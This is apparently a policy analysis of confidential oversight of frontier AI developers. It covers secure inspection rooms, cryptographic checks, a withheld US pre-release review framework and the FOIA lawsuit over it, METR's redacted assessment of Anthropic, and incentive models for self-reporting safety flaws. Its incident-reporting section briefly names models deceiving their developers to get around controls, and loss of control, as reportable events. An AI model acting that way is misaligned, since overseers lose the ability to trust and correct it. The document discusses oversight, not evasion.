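Documents are better suited to a secure room. Inspectors read them on the company's computers, which have no outside connection, and leave with notes but no files. Other industries use such rooms routinely, so the method needs no new technology. Inspectors may be able to read everything, but they cannot easily run their own software on the logs or compare one developer's plan with another's. They also need enough time to do the work. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

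Security clearances lower *p*, the chance that an insider leaks, and governments have issued them for decades. People who hold them can still see all the information. But requiring clearances shrinks the pool of experts, often by excluding foreign researchers, and cleared inspectors may be unable to ask an outside scientist whether a strange result makes sense. Clearances also do little to lower *r*, since a hacker can steal a file from a trustworthy official.

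Summaries leave the least to steal, but someone needs to check them. OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A thief would have learned almost nothing from that statement, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Inspectors with a right to check could pick records at random and read them on site. If a developer has misreported 5 of 100 test records, a random sample of 10 has a 42% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 30 has an 84% chance. Sampling is a standard auditing technique and would work for AI now, but it would not reveal tests that the developer left off the list of records or never ran.

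Cryptography can replace some of the remaining trust. The simplest tool is a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A developer could give the agency a hash of its model's weights, and inspectors could later use it to confirm that the file on the developer's servers matches the model they tested. Hashes are a mature technology, though inspectors would still have to check that the servers use that file.

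More ambitious methods are less ready. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about a model, such as its score on a test, without revealing the model. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where an evaluator can run secret tests on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues judged in January 2026 that such tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still required all parties to be online at once. Even a perfect proof covers only the statement chosen for it, so if a model passes a biology test, inspectors learn nothing about dangers the test leaves out.

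Officials who keep no records may also struggle to defend a decision. They would need evidence at a hearing under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, and a developer with the only copy of a damaging log could delete it. With only a hash, the agency could detect changes to the log but not recover it. The agency therefore needs its own copy of the few records that might justify an order. It could encrypt them, leave the key with a court, and delete them on a fixed date unless a case is under way.

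## Confidential oversight and public accountability

Confidential oversight is supervision in which officials see rules, evidence or decisions that the public does not. It protects companies' secrets, but it can hide an agency's mistakes and favoritism. The US government's scheme for reviewing frontier models before release keeps its rules, evidence and decisions from the public, although the reasons for secrecy are much stronger for evidence than for rules.

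### Who needs to see what

Rules are the standards and procedures that officials apply, such as which models need a review and who may use them early. Evidence is what officials learn about a particular model, such as a transcript of a dangerous test. Decisions are what officials do with the evidence, such as clearing a model for release.

| Who | Rules | Evidence | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer under review | All except the test questions | Everything about its own models | Every decision about it, with full reasons |
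| Courts | All | Whatever a disputed decision rests on, in private if necessary | Any that someone challenges |
| Legislators | All | Summaries, with originals for a few cleared members | All, promptly |
| Outside experts | All except the test questions | Enough to repeat some of the tests | Outcomes and technical reasons |
| Public | All except the test questions | Main findings | Outcomes and short reasons, with sensitive details later |

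One reason for secrecy is to protect developers' files and an agency's own test questions from theft and commercial leakage. Another is to encourage candor. Officials may stop writing down their doubts if they expect their drafts to appear in the press, and companies may report more of their own problems if the reports stay confidential.

These arguments justify hiding test questions, results and drafts, but rarely a final rule. A driving examiner can keep the test route secret even though the traffic laws are public. If the rules are secret, a company cannot be sure it is complying, a lawyer cannot show that an official broke them, and a scientist cannot point out that the rules measure the wrong thing. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed failure to publish rules among eight ways of failing to make law.

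A rule can occasionally be sensitive in itself. For example, if the threshold for review would reveal to foreign governments which cyberattacks American networks cannot withstand, officials could withhold the threshold and publish the rest.

### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access and a classified benchmarking process that sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. According to the text in the Federal Register, developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and choose those partners with the government. The order does not call the framework itself classified.

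Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two days later the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. An unnamed official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with selected companies.

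Some of the framework's contents leaked, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, collects the press reports. The framework covers closed-source models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, but it apparently defines neither "closed-source" nor "advanced capabilities" clearly. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the 30-day review. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's employees face restrictions on using it. Models with openly published weights are exempt, although the government cannot recall them after release.

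More than two dozen organizations from left and right, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, objected to the selective briefing and asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. In their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accept that officials may need to withhold some portions, but warn that showing the rules only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and make regulatory capture easier. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes the same complaint as the coalition.

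It is unclear how much this hurts small developers. Most do not train frontier models, and open-source developers are exempt. Businesses that depend on the large developers have a stronger complaint. Arthur Rothrock, whose company sells litigation software built on frontier models, lost access to two of them without notice during the June order against Anthropic. He told the court that about a hundred organizations reportedly get models early, and that he could not find out whether his competitors were among them or how to apply. Griff Bohm, who invests in AI safety companies, supports reviews before release but said that investors cannot price the effect of rules they cannot read. Both men were helping Protect Democracy's case, and nobody has measured how much investment the secrecy has prevented. Still, their problem is easy to understand, and it would exist even if the rules were good.

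Legislators had the same difficulty. California was considering SB 813, a bill on AI standards that might overlap with the federal framework. State Senator Josh Becker told the court that the legislature "cannot harmonize with what it cannot see".

### The records lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy filed requests with four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone obtain government records unless one of nine exemptions applies. It asked for the framework, and asked who was taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. The requests also covered a related program called GOLD EAGLE, in which AI companies and the government find and fix software vulnerabilities.

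The Office of the National Cyber Director answered that it had too few staff to reply within 20 days. This was believable, since its *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) lists a backlog of 144 requests in a quarter when only 13 new ones arrived. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for the records by the end of the month, arguing that they would be of little use once legislators and businesses had made their decisions. The two sides reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request.

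The government replied on 30 October and released nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying index, a list that identifies each withheld record without revealing its contents. There were 30 records, with 60 pages in total:

- A seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a cybersecurity statute, and the privileges that protect presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.
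- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from 24 May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. It cited the same privileges.
- 28 emails and letters to AI developers, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a model before release. The government cited national security, the cybersecurity statute and commercial confidentiality, because the names came from the developers' customer lists.

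The letter said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that officials could not separate any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

Some of the reasons for withholding look weak when applied to the framework itself. FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified information, yet in August an official spoke as if the framework were unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules allow in limited circumstances, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The privilege for internal deliberation mainly protects the advice that leads to a decision. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court refused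 to let agencies use it to hide the rules they apply. A federal judge in Washington went further in 2013 and ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid, because the privilege for presidential communications did not justify keeping governing rules secret.

The cybersecurity statute protects threat information that companies share with the government, so it is an odd basis for withholding a procedure that officials wrote. FOIA Advisor reports one court's view that an agency need not release even the harmless parts of a record protected by this kind of statute. If the judge here agreed, one sensitive paragraph could keep all seven pages secret. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security, so Protect Democracy could lose even if it has the better argument about openness.

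The government could have protected most of what it cared about while releasing much more. The framework is a rule, so officials could publish it with any sensitive thresholds removed. The May draft can stay secret if the government publishes a short statement of its legal authority. The letters record decisions about who gets early access. Naming a power company might help a spy find a powerful model, but publishing the criteria for choosing partners and the number in each industry would not. Without those criteria, outsiders can't check whether the government has favored its friends. Justin Hendrix, who runs Tech Policy Press, told the court that the secrecy had kept the publication's reporters from investigating this.

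### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to let an independent outsider examine confidential information and tell the public what it means. METR tried this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. Faster progress leaves less time to make each new model safe. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

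METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but said this was very uncertain.

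Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

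Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgment. How far they should do so depends on what it concluded, and they need the evidence most when it reports good news. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed some danger threshold. A sound evaluator gives the right answer 80% of the time, while a lenient one always gives an all-clear. If the reader is certain that the evaluator is sound, an all-clear lowers the probability of danger to about 10%. If the evaluator is equally likely to be sound or lenient, an all-clear lowers it only to 22%. But a warning raises the probability to 63% in either case, because a lenient evaluator never gives one.

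METR did criticize Anthropic. The company had published a report in August on the risks of automated AI research, and METR read a longer private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

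An outsider with access thus corrected a misleading impression that ordinary readers could not have noticed. The criticism is more credible than praise would have been, because Anthropic could have refused the assessment. The estimate of the speed-up is harder to judge, since fast progress alarms regulators but attracts investors. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even a competent evaluator can choose the wrong one, and other experts cannot offer a better one without seeing the data.

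The trade secrets involved may explain why Anthropic removed so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Evidence about how a company speeds up its research is more useful to competitors than evidence about that danger. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but the company made the decision itself and no neutral party could overrule it.

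### How bank supervisors divide the secret from the public

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI oversight with bank regulation, where outside auditors and customers need to know what counts as a violation. Bank supervisors in the United States publish their rules but keep most of their evidence secret, including examination reports and the ratings in them, which banks may not publish either. This is mainly because a poor rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which might destroy a bank that could have recovered.

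This secrecy can also hide weak supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned this seven weeks later from the Federal Reserve's own review, which concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Publishing the findings earlier might have forced supervisors to act, or it might have started the run on the bank sooner.

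The Federal Reserve publishes the results of its stress tests, which estimate how much capital each large bank would have left after a severe recession. In the first test, in 2009, 10 of the 19 banks needed to raise a total of about $75 billion. The government could safely announce this because it had promised to supply any capital that investors would not. Publishing the results of an unreliable test can backfire. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the European regulators' stress test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October.

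Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra set out the economic arguments in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (2014). Disclosure lets investors punish reckless banks and lets outsiders judge the supervisor, but it has four possible costs:

- Banks that do not yet know which of them is weak can insure one another. Once everyone knows, nobody will insure the weak ones.
- Banks may choose investments that look good in the test instead of investments that are good.
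- Investors may overreact to a published result because each expects the others to react.
- Traders may do less research of their own, so supervisors learn less from market prices.

Designing for the test is the most serious of these drawbacks for AI, because developers can tune a model to a known benchmark. Overreaction is less dangerous, because losing customers does not make a developer's model unsafe, whereas losing depositors can ruin a bank. Official results might discourage some outside research on models, but they would also give researchers findings to check.

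Studies of banks support some of these concerns. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) found that stress test results moved share prices and increased trading, so investors learned something from them, but found no sign that private research declined. Cornett and colleagues (2020) found that tested banks raised their capital more than other banks did for the quarter when a test began, and that the difference later reversed. Neither result shows whether publication made banks safer.

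Banks have also objected to secret tests. For years the Federal Reserve published the results of its stress tests but not the full models behind them, partly because banks might have learned to exploit the models. Banking groups sued in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models. An AI agency has a stronger reason to keep its test questions secret, because an AI model can memorize the answers. But the agency could publish which abilities it tests for, how it scores them, and the questions it no longer uses.

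### Substitutes for publicity

When officials have good reasons for secrecy, other arrangements can do part of the public's job.

*Cleared legislative committees* can read everything quickly, but their members may be unable to tell anyone what they find. From 2006 the US government relied on a secret interpretation of a surveillance law to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that the interpretation would shock the public, but they could not reveal it. The public found out through a leak in 2013. Two years later an appeals court held that the law had never authorized the program, and Congress ended it. Cleared members can check sensitive evidence, but their review is a poor substitute for publishing a rule.

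*Inspectors general*, who audit agencies from within, could check whether officials applied the framework in the same way to every developer. They can demand internal records and publish a summary. American law requires an inspector general to investigate when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million. Congress could also require an investigation after every emergency order, so that no official could decide against one. But a president can remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

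*Delayed publication* suits secrets that lose their value over time. A list of partners with early access matters less to a spy once everybody can use the model, and research methods from 2026 may be of little use to a competitor in 2028. A law should set the publication date in advance and require officials to justify any extension. Delayed publication doesn't help a company that needs to contest a decision now, and instructions for making a pathogen may never become safe to publish.

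*Redaction with a right of challenge* stops the party with something to hide from having the final word. FOIA offers such a right, but Protect Democracy waited 84 days just to receive the refusal. A court challenge may also succeed only in part, as in an October 2026 case about records on the tax agency's AI models, listed in the Justice Department's *Court Decisions Overview*. METR had no comparable right against Anthropic, but its list of withheld evidence would be a good starting point for one. A cleared reviewer could use the list to make the company justify each removal within, say, 30 days. The reviewer would be another possible source of leaks, but would need to see only the disputed passages.

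*Published statistics* reveal the least. The government could report how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how often it asked for changes. But in an industry with five to ten frontier developers, readers could often guess which company a number described. Statistics are also weak evidence of favoritism. Suppose officials promptly cleared nine of ten models from friendly companies and only five of ten from critics. If those 14 prompt clearances had been spread at random across the 20 models, a gap at least that large in the friendly companies' favor would still appear about 7% of the time. With so few cases, a short public explanation of each decision would be much more informative and would take officials little extra work.

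## Why penalties can silence the people who know

Confidentiality makes bad news easier to share, but a company deciding whether to tell its regulator about a dangerous flaw will usually care more that it might be fined or ordered to halt. Economists have studied this choice since the 1990s, mostly among polluters.

### Fines and the decision to report

Suppose a developer discovers that it has broken a safety rule. If it says nothing, there is a probability *p* that the government finds out anyway and imposes a penalty *S*, so silence has an expected cost of *pS*. If the developer reports the violation, it pays a fine *r* for certain. It therefore saves money by reporting when

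*r* < *pS*.

If the fine for a concealed violation (*S*) is $10 million and the chance of being caught (*p*) is 20%, a developer that stays silent pays $2 million on average. It therefore reports the violation if the fine for a reported one is under $2 million, but stays silent if that fine is also $10 million.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that a discount of more than 80% need not weaken deterrence. Before breaking a rule, a company compares what it will gain with what it expects to pay. Without a discount, it would stay silent and expect to pay $2 million on average. With a reporting fine of just under $2 million, it would report and pay almost the same amount, so breaking the rule is about as attractive as before. Full immunity would weaken deterrence, because the company could break the rule, confess and keep the profit.

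The right discount for confessing depends on how likely the government is to discover the violation by itself. Kaplow and Shavell argue that someone who confesses should get a large reduction if the police have little evidence and a small one if they already have a lot. They also suggest that a company may stay silent even under a sensible scheme because it underestimates its chance of being caught, does not realize that it has broken a rule, or knows that its violation is unusually hard to detect.

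In their model, the main benefit of reporting is that the authority need not examine people who confess. With so few frontier developers, this would save very little. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, identified a benefit that matters more for AI. Companies that report a problem always make the repairs worth making, whereas companies that hide it clean it up only if the authorities catch them. Suppose a flaw will do $30 million of damage to other people unless the developer spends $5 million fixing it. If developers stay silent and officials catch a fifth of them in time, the average cost of damage and repairs is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = $25 million. If they all report, it is $5 million.

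### When a report can lead to a halt

These models assume that the matter ends once a company confesses and pays its fine. But an official who can halt an AI model may do so after learning of a flaw, no matter who reported it. Suppose any problem the government knows about carries a 10% chance of a halt that costs the developer $100 million. The expected cost of the halt, *H*, is then $10 million.

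Reporting now costs $10 million even with full immunity from fines. Silence costs 0.2 × (10 + 10) = $4 million, because the developer faces both the penalty and the possible halt only if the government finds out. The developer stays silent. If *p* rises to 60%, silence costs $12 million and the developer reports. In general, a developer with full immunity from fines reports when *H* < *p*(*S* + *H*), which means

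*p* > *H*/(*S* + *H*).

Here the threshold is 10/20, or 50%. Better detection is not enough without immunity. At *p* = 60%, a developer that had to pay the full penalty after reporting would face a cost of $20 million, compared with $12 million for staying silent. Immunity is also not enough when detection is unlikely, as the case of *p* = 20% shows. A regulator who wants reports has to offer leniency and have a good chance of discovering what companies hide.

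Officials could also make halts less costly. At *p* = 20%, a developer with immunity reports if *H* is below $2.5 million, as it would be with a 10% chance of a halt costing less than $25 million. Suspending one risky feature might cost that little. Third, officials could raise the penalty for concealment alone. If *S* exceeds $40 million, silence becomes more expensive than reporting even when *p* is only 20%. But a heavy penalty for concealment also gives a company a new reason to avoid learning things it would have to report.

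### Penalties for knowing can reward ignorance

The Coors Brewing Company once carried out a costly environmental review of its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. Coors told the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, note that the state would never have known of the violations without the company's review. Other companies could conclude that they are better off not investigating themselves.

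Pfaff and Sanchirico analyze this earlier decision. An investigation leaves documents and witnesses, which make the government more likely to discover any violation the company leaves unfixed. In their numerical example, the government detects a violation 30% of the time if the company has investigated and 15% if it has not. Suppose the violation does $9 million of harm and the fine is $30 million. A company that knows about the violation expects to pay $9 million if it does nothing, so it would spend $5 million on a repair. But a company that has not investigated expects to pay only $4.5 million. If investigating costs $1 million, investigating and repairing cost $6 million in total, so the company would rather not investigate, even though doing both would save society $3 million.

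Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic remedy is a higher fine for companies that did not investigate. In this example, a $60 million fine would make ignorance cost $9 million on average, so the company would investigate. But regulators often cannot tell which companies investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose using the way officials discovered a violation as a clue. In their example, officials find revealing documents in 70% of the cases they detect at companies that investigated, but in only 20% of those at companies that did not. Fining companies one and a third times the harm when officials find such documents, and eight times the harm when they don't, gives both kinds of company an expected fine equal to the harm. (The article prints "one-third" for the lower fine, but the sums balance only at one and a third.) This would be hard to defend in public, because a company with incriminating memos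 would pay a sixth of what a company without them paid, while criminal law usually punishes people more if they knew.

For AI, it would be simpler to make certain tests compulsory and punish developers who skip them. The table shows the expected cost of each choice for the developer facing a possible halt, if the model has a dangerous flaw, *p* is 20% and reporters have full immunity from fines. It excludes the cost of testing.

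| Penalties | Test and report | Test and conceal | Don't test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million for concealment | $10 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| $50 million for concealment | $10 million | $12 million | $2 million |
| $50 million for concealment and $50 million for skipping a required test | $10 million | $12 million | $12 million |

Raising the penalty for concealment makes reporting a known flaw cheaper than hiding it, but not testing at all is cheaper still. Only the third set of penalties makes testing and reporting the cheapest choice. The table also makes the first two sets look better than they are, because it assumes that test records do not raise the chance of discovery. However, legislators can require tests only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and a developer can run a required test badly. Outside evaluators would have to check how hard the developer looked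 for problems.

### The company and its employees

The analysis so far has treated the company as a single decision-maker, as Pfaff and Sanchirico's model does. In practice, an engineer or manager usually notices a flaw first, and that person does not pay the company's fines.

Suppose a manager would lose a $300,000 bonus if a flaw delayed a launch. If the manager says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the company later finds out and dismisses the manager, which would cost the manager $1 million. Silence therefore costs the manager $100,000 on average, compared with $300,000 for speaking up. Immunity for the company changes neither figure, so executives who would willingly report the flaw may never hear of it. The executives could fix this by paying the bonus even when a safety problem causes the delay. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the logic of their model also applies inside companies,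 as when an employer treats staff who admit to drug use or theft more leniently than staff it catches.

Employees sometimes want to report a flaw that their company would rather keep quiet. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers as a way to learn more about developers, and it can also change what the company itself decides to report. Suppose ten employees know of a flaw, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the government. The chance that at least one does is about 40%. Together with the 20% chance that officials discover the flaw in some other way, this raises *p* to about 52%, just above the 50% at which the developer with immunity reports the flaw itself. But the company could respond by telling fewer people. If only three employees know, *p* is about 31%, so the company stays silent and has seven fewer people who might help fix the flaw.

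When several people have taken part in a cover-up, a regulator can set them against each other by giving the most lenient treatment to whoever confesses first. Landeo and Spier (2018) model this policy in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* and find that the race to confess speeds up detection and strengthens deterrence. The policy would do little about a flaw that only one engineer has noticed.

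### Aviation: reports without punishment

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so the following year NASA, which has no power over them, began running what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

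The program also offers limited immunity when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. A pilot who reported the event to NASA within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, although the violation still goes on record. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and it is unavailable to anyone found to have broken the rules in the previous five years. It is most useful to pilots who think an air traffic controller or a radar record may already have exposed them, so here too the risk of detection makes immunity more attractive.

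Pilots, controllers and others have filed well over a million reports. That number shows they are willing to report, but it can't show whether the reports made flying safer. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) cites a 2004 finding by Congress's audit office that the FAA and NASA had no formal national program for evaluating the system.

In 2001, Denmark passed a law protecting air traffic controllers who reported mistakes. The country's air traffic control company, Naviair, received about 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year under it. Reports of aircraft getting too close to each other rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Most of the new reports therefore concerned lesser matters, but the law also seems to have led controllers to report more of the serious incidents, since dangerous encounters are unlikely to have tripled in a single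 year.

Two features of aviation reporting would be hard to copy for AI. The AI industry is so small that readers could often identify a company even with its name removed from a report. And a pilot's report of a confusing runway approach can lead to a warning for all pilots without grounding the one who filed it, whereas a report about a dangerous model may require officials to restrict that model. Aviation's system would work better for near misses, such as a safeguard that failed in a test and that every developer should check.

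### Pollution: many reports, mostly about paperwork

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic audits can avoid the whole "gravity" part of the penalty, which reflects how serious the violation was. If the company finds the violation another way, the reduction is 75%. It must usually disclose the violation within 21 days and correct it within 60. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm, and companies may still have to pay back any money they saved by breaking the rules.

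More than 10,000 organizations have used the policy to disclose violations at nearly 28,000 facilities, according to the National Law Review. But *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) found that early disclosures were mostly minor. The study compared cases under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with violations that the EPA had pursued through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations and 17.0% of the others. Before any reduction, the average fine was $5,674 in the self-disclosed cases, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in those it took to federal court.

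The repayment rule may explain much of this difference. Let *x* be the share of the penalty that the EPA waives. A company that reports pays the remaining share, 1 − *x*, while a silent company pays the full penalty with probability *p*. Reporting is cheaper when *p* > 1 − *x*. The telephone company GTE disclosed hundreds of failures to notify local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The EPA waived a gravity penalty of $2.38 million, and GTE paid back only $52,264 in savings. Since *x* was about 98%, reporting was worthwhile if GTE thought it had more than about a 2% chance of being caught. A factory that had saved a lot by not installing a filter might have an *x* of 50%, and would report only if it thought it had at least a 50% chance of being caught.

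Pfaff and colleagues also suggest that some companies may disclose trivial violations to distract inspectors from serious ones. They could not test this, but the possibility is a reason not to reward an AI developer simply for the number of reports it files.

Inspections seem to encourage disclosure. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel 2008) found that facilities were more likely to use the Audit Policy if they had recently experienced one of several enforcement measures, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This fits the prediction that detection and immunity work together, although not every analysis of the policy has found a link with inspections. But *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* reports that frequently inspected facilities disclose more and then receive fewer inspections, so some may disclose in order to be inspected less.

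Whether disclosure leads to improvement depends on who discloses. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, by Toffel and Short, tracked accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution. On average, facilities had fewer of them after committing to police themselves. The evidence of improvement was strong for facilities with clean compliance records, but there was no such evidence for those with poor records. With the second group, the government gave up penalties and received reports, but there was no detectable gain in safety. Facilities chose whether to disclose, so even the first group's improvement may partly reflect better management that would have reduced accidents anyway. The version published in 2011 found that regulators moved enforcement away from facilities that reported themselves. An AI regulator that did the same for every developer that reported would lower *p* for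 some of the companies that most needed watching.

### When enforcement and candor conflict

If confessing to a violation hurts a company as much as being caught, the company will stay silent unless discovery is certain. People who say that enforcement destroys candor usually assume the two are equally harmful, but legislators choose how to treat companies that confess. The Danish law and the Audit Policy both reduced the penalty for people who disclosed violations, and both led people to disclose them. A tougher penalty for concealment should encourage candor if the reduced penalty for reporting stays in place.

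The claim also leaves out inspectors, who can find problems before anyone reports them, and Toffel's results suggest that companies disclose more when they feel watched. Some evidence points the other way. Pfarrer and colleagues studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, of which 170 voluntarily corrected their published earnings after wrongdoing. Companies were less likely to come forward in response to formal regulatory sanctions and more likely to do so under informal pressure from others in their industry. A company that corrects its earnings may still face angry shareholders and lawsuits, which no regulator can waive, so sanctions may have made confession look more dangerous without making it a better option than silence. If so, an AI developer that expects customers to sue over a reported flaw would behave similarly.

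The conflict between penalizing developers and finding out about dangers also depends on whether developers can choose not to look. A developer cannot protect itself that way where the law requires a test and an outsider checks it. For dangers that no required test covers, the conflict remains, and fines based on what a company "knew" will make it worse.

The assumption that is hardest to remove concerns the halt. A regulator can promise not to fine an honest developer, but cannot responsibly promise to leave a dangerous model running. In the general case, a developer reports when

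*r* + *H* < *p*(*S* + *H*).

For a minor flaw, *H* is close to zero and a discount is enough. For a flaw serious enough that officials would halt the model 80% of the time, *H* is $80 million. With full immunity for reporting and a $10 million penalty for concealment, the developer would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 89%. Leniency therefore works worst for the flaws that officials most need to hear about. At a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $320 million. If inspectors and protected whistleblowers raised that chance to 60%, a penalty of about $54 million would be enough.

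## Incident reporting by AI developers in practice

The maximum penalty for hiding a safety incident varies widely between AI laws. A developer with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The laws also define incidents differently, which matters as much as the size of the fine because a company does not have to report anything the definition leaves out.

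### What developers must report

The table compares the laws in force with the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act. The Future of Privacy Forum is the source for the state deadlines and penalties.

| Law | Reportable events | Deadline | Recipient | Top civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mostly events that have already caused harm | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
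| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Mostly events that have already caused harm | 72 hours | State officials | $3 million per repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | Theft of weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception by models | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce | $1 million per violation per day |

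California's law shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The FRONTIER Act would do the same, requiring the developer to tell a law enforcement agency within that time. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific limits for "undue delay": two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

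LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* examines gaps in European and Californian law. Under SB 53, developers must report stolen weights and loss of control only if they cause death or bodily injury, so a developer might have no duty to tell California that a foreign state had stolen its frontier model. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer must report it even without any injury, but only if the behavior shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI thinks no developer can judge with confidence. The U.S. House of Representatives bill keeps this condition for deception, but would require developers to report theft of weights and loss of control whether or not anyone is hurt.

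SB 53 also requires little detail in incident reports. A report must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 gives state officials no power to demand a follow-up. Large developers also send the state confidential quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, but they decide which assessments to carry out, so a company can report less by assessing less. The FRONTIER Act would require similar quarterly summaries, though it would let the Under Secretary ask for more detail in incident reports.

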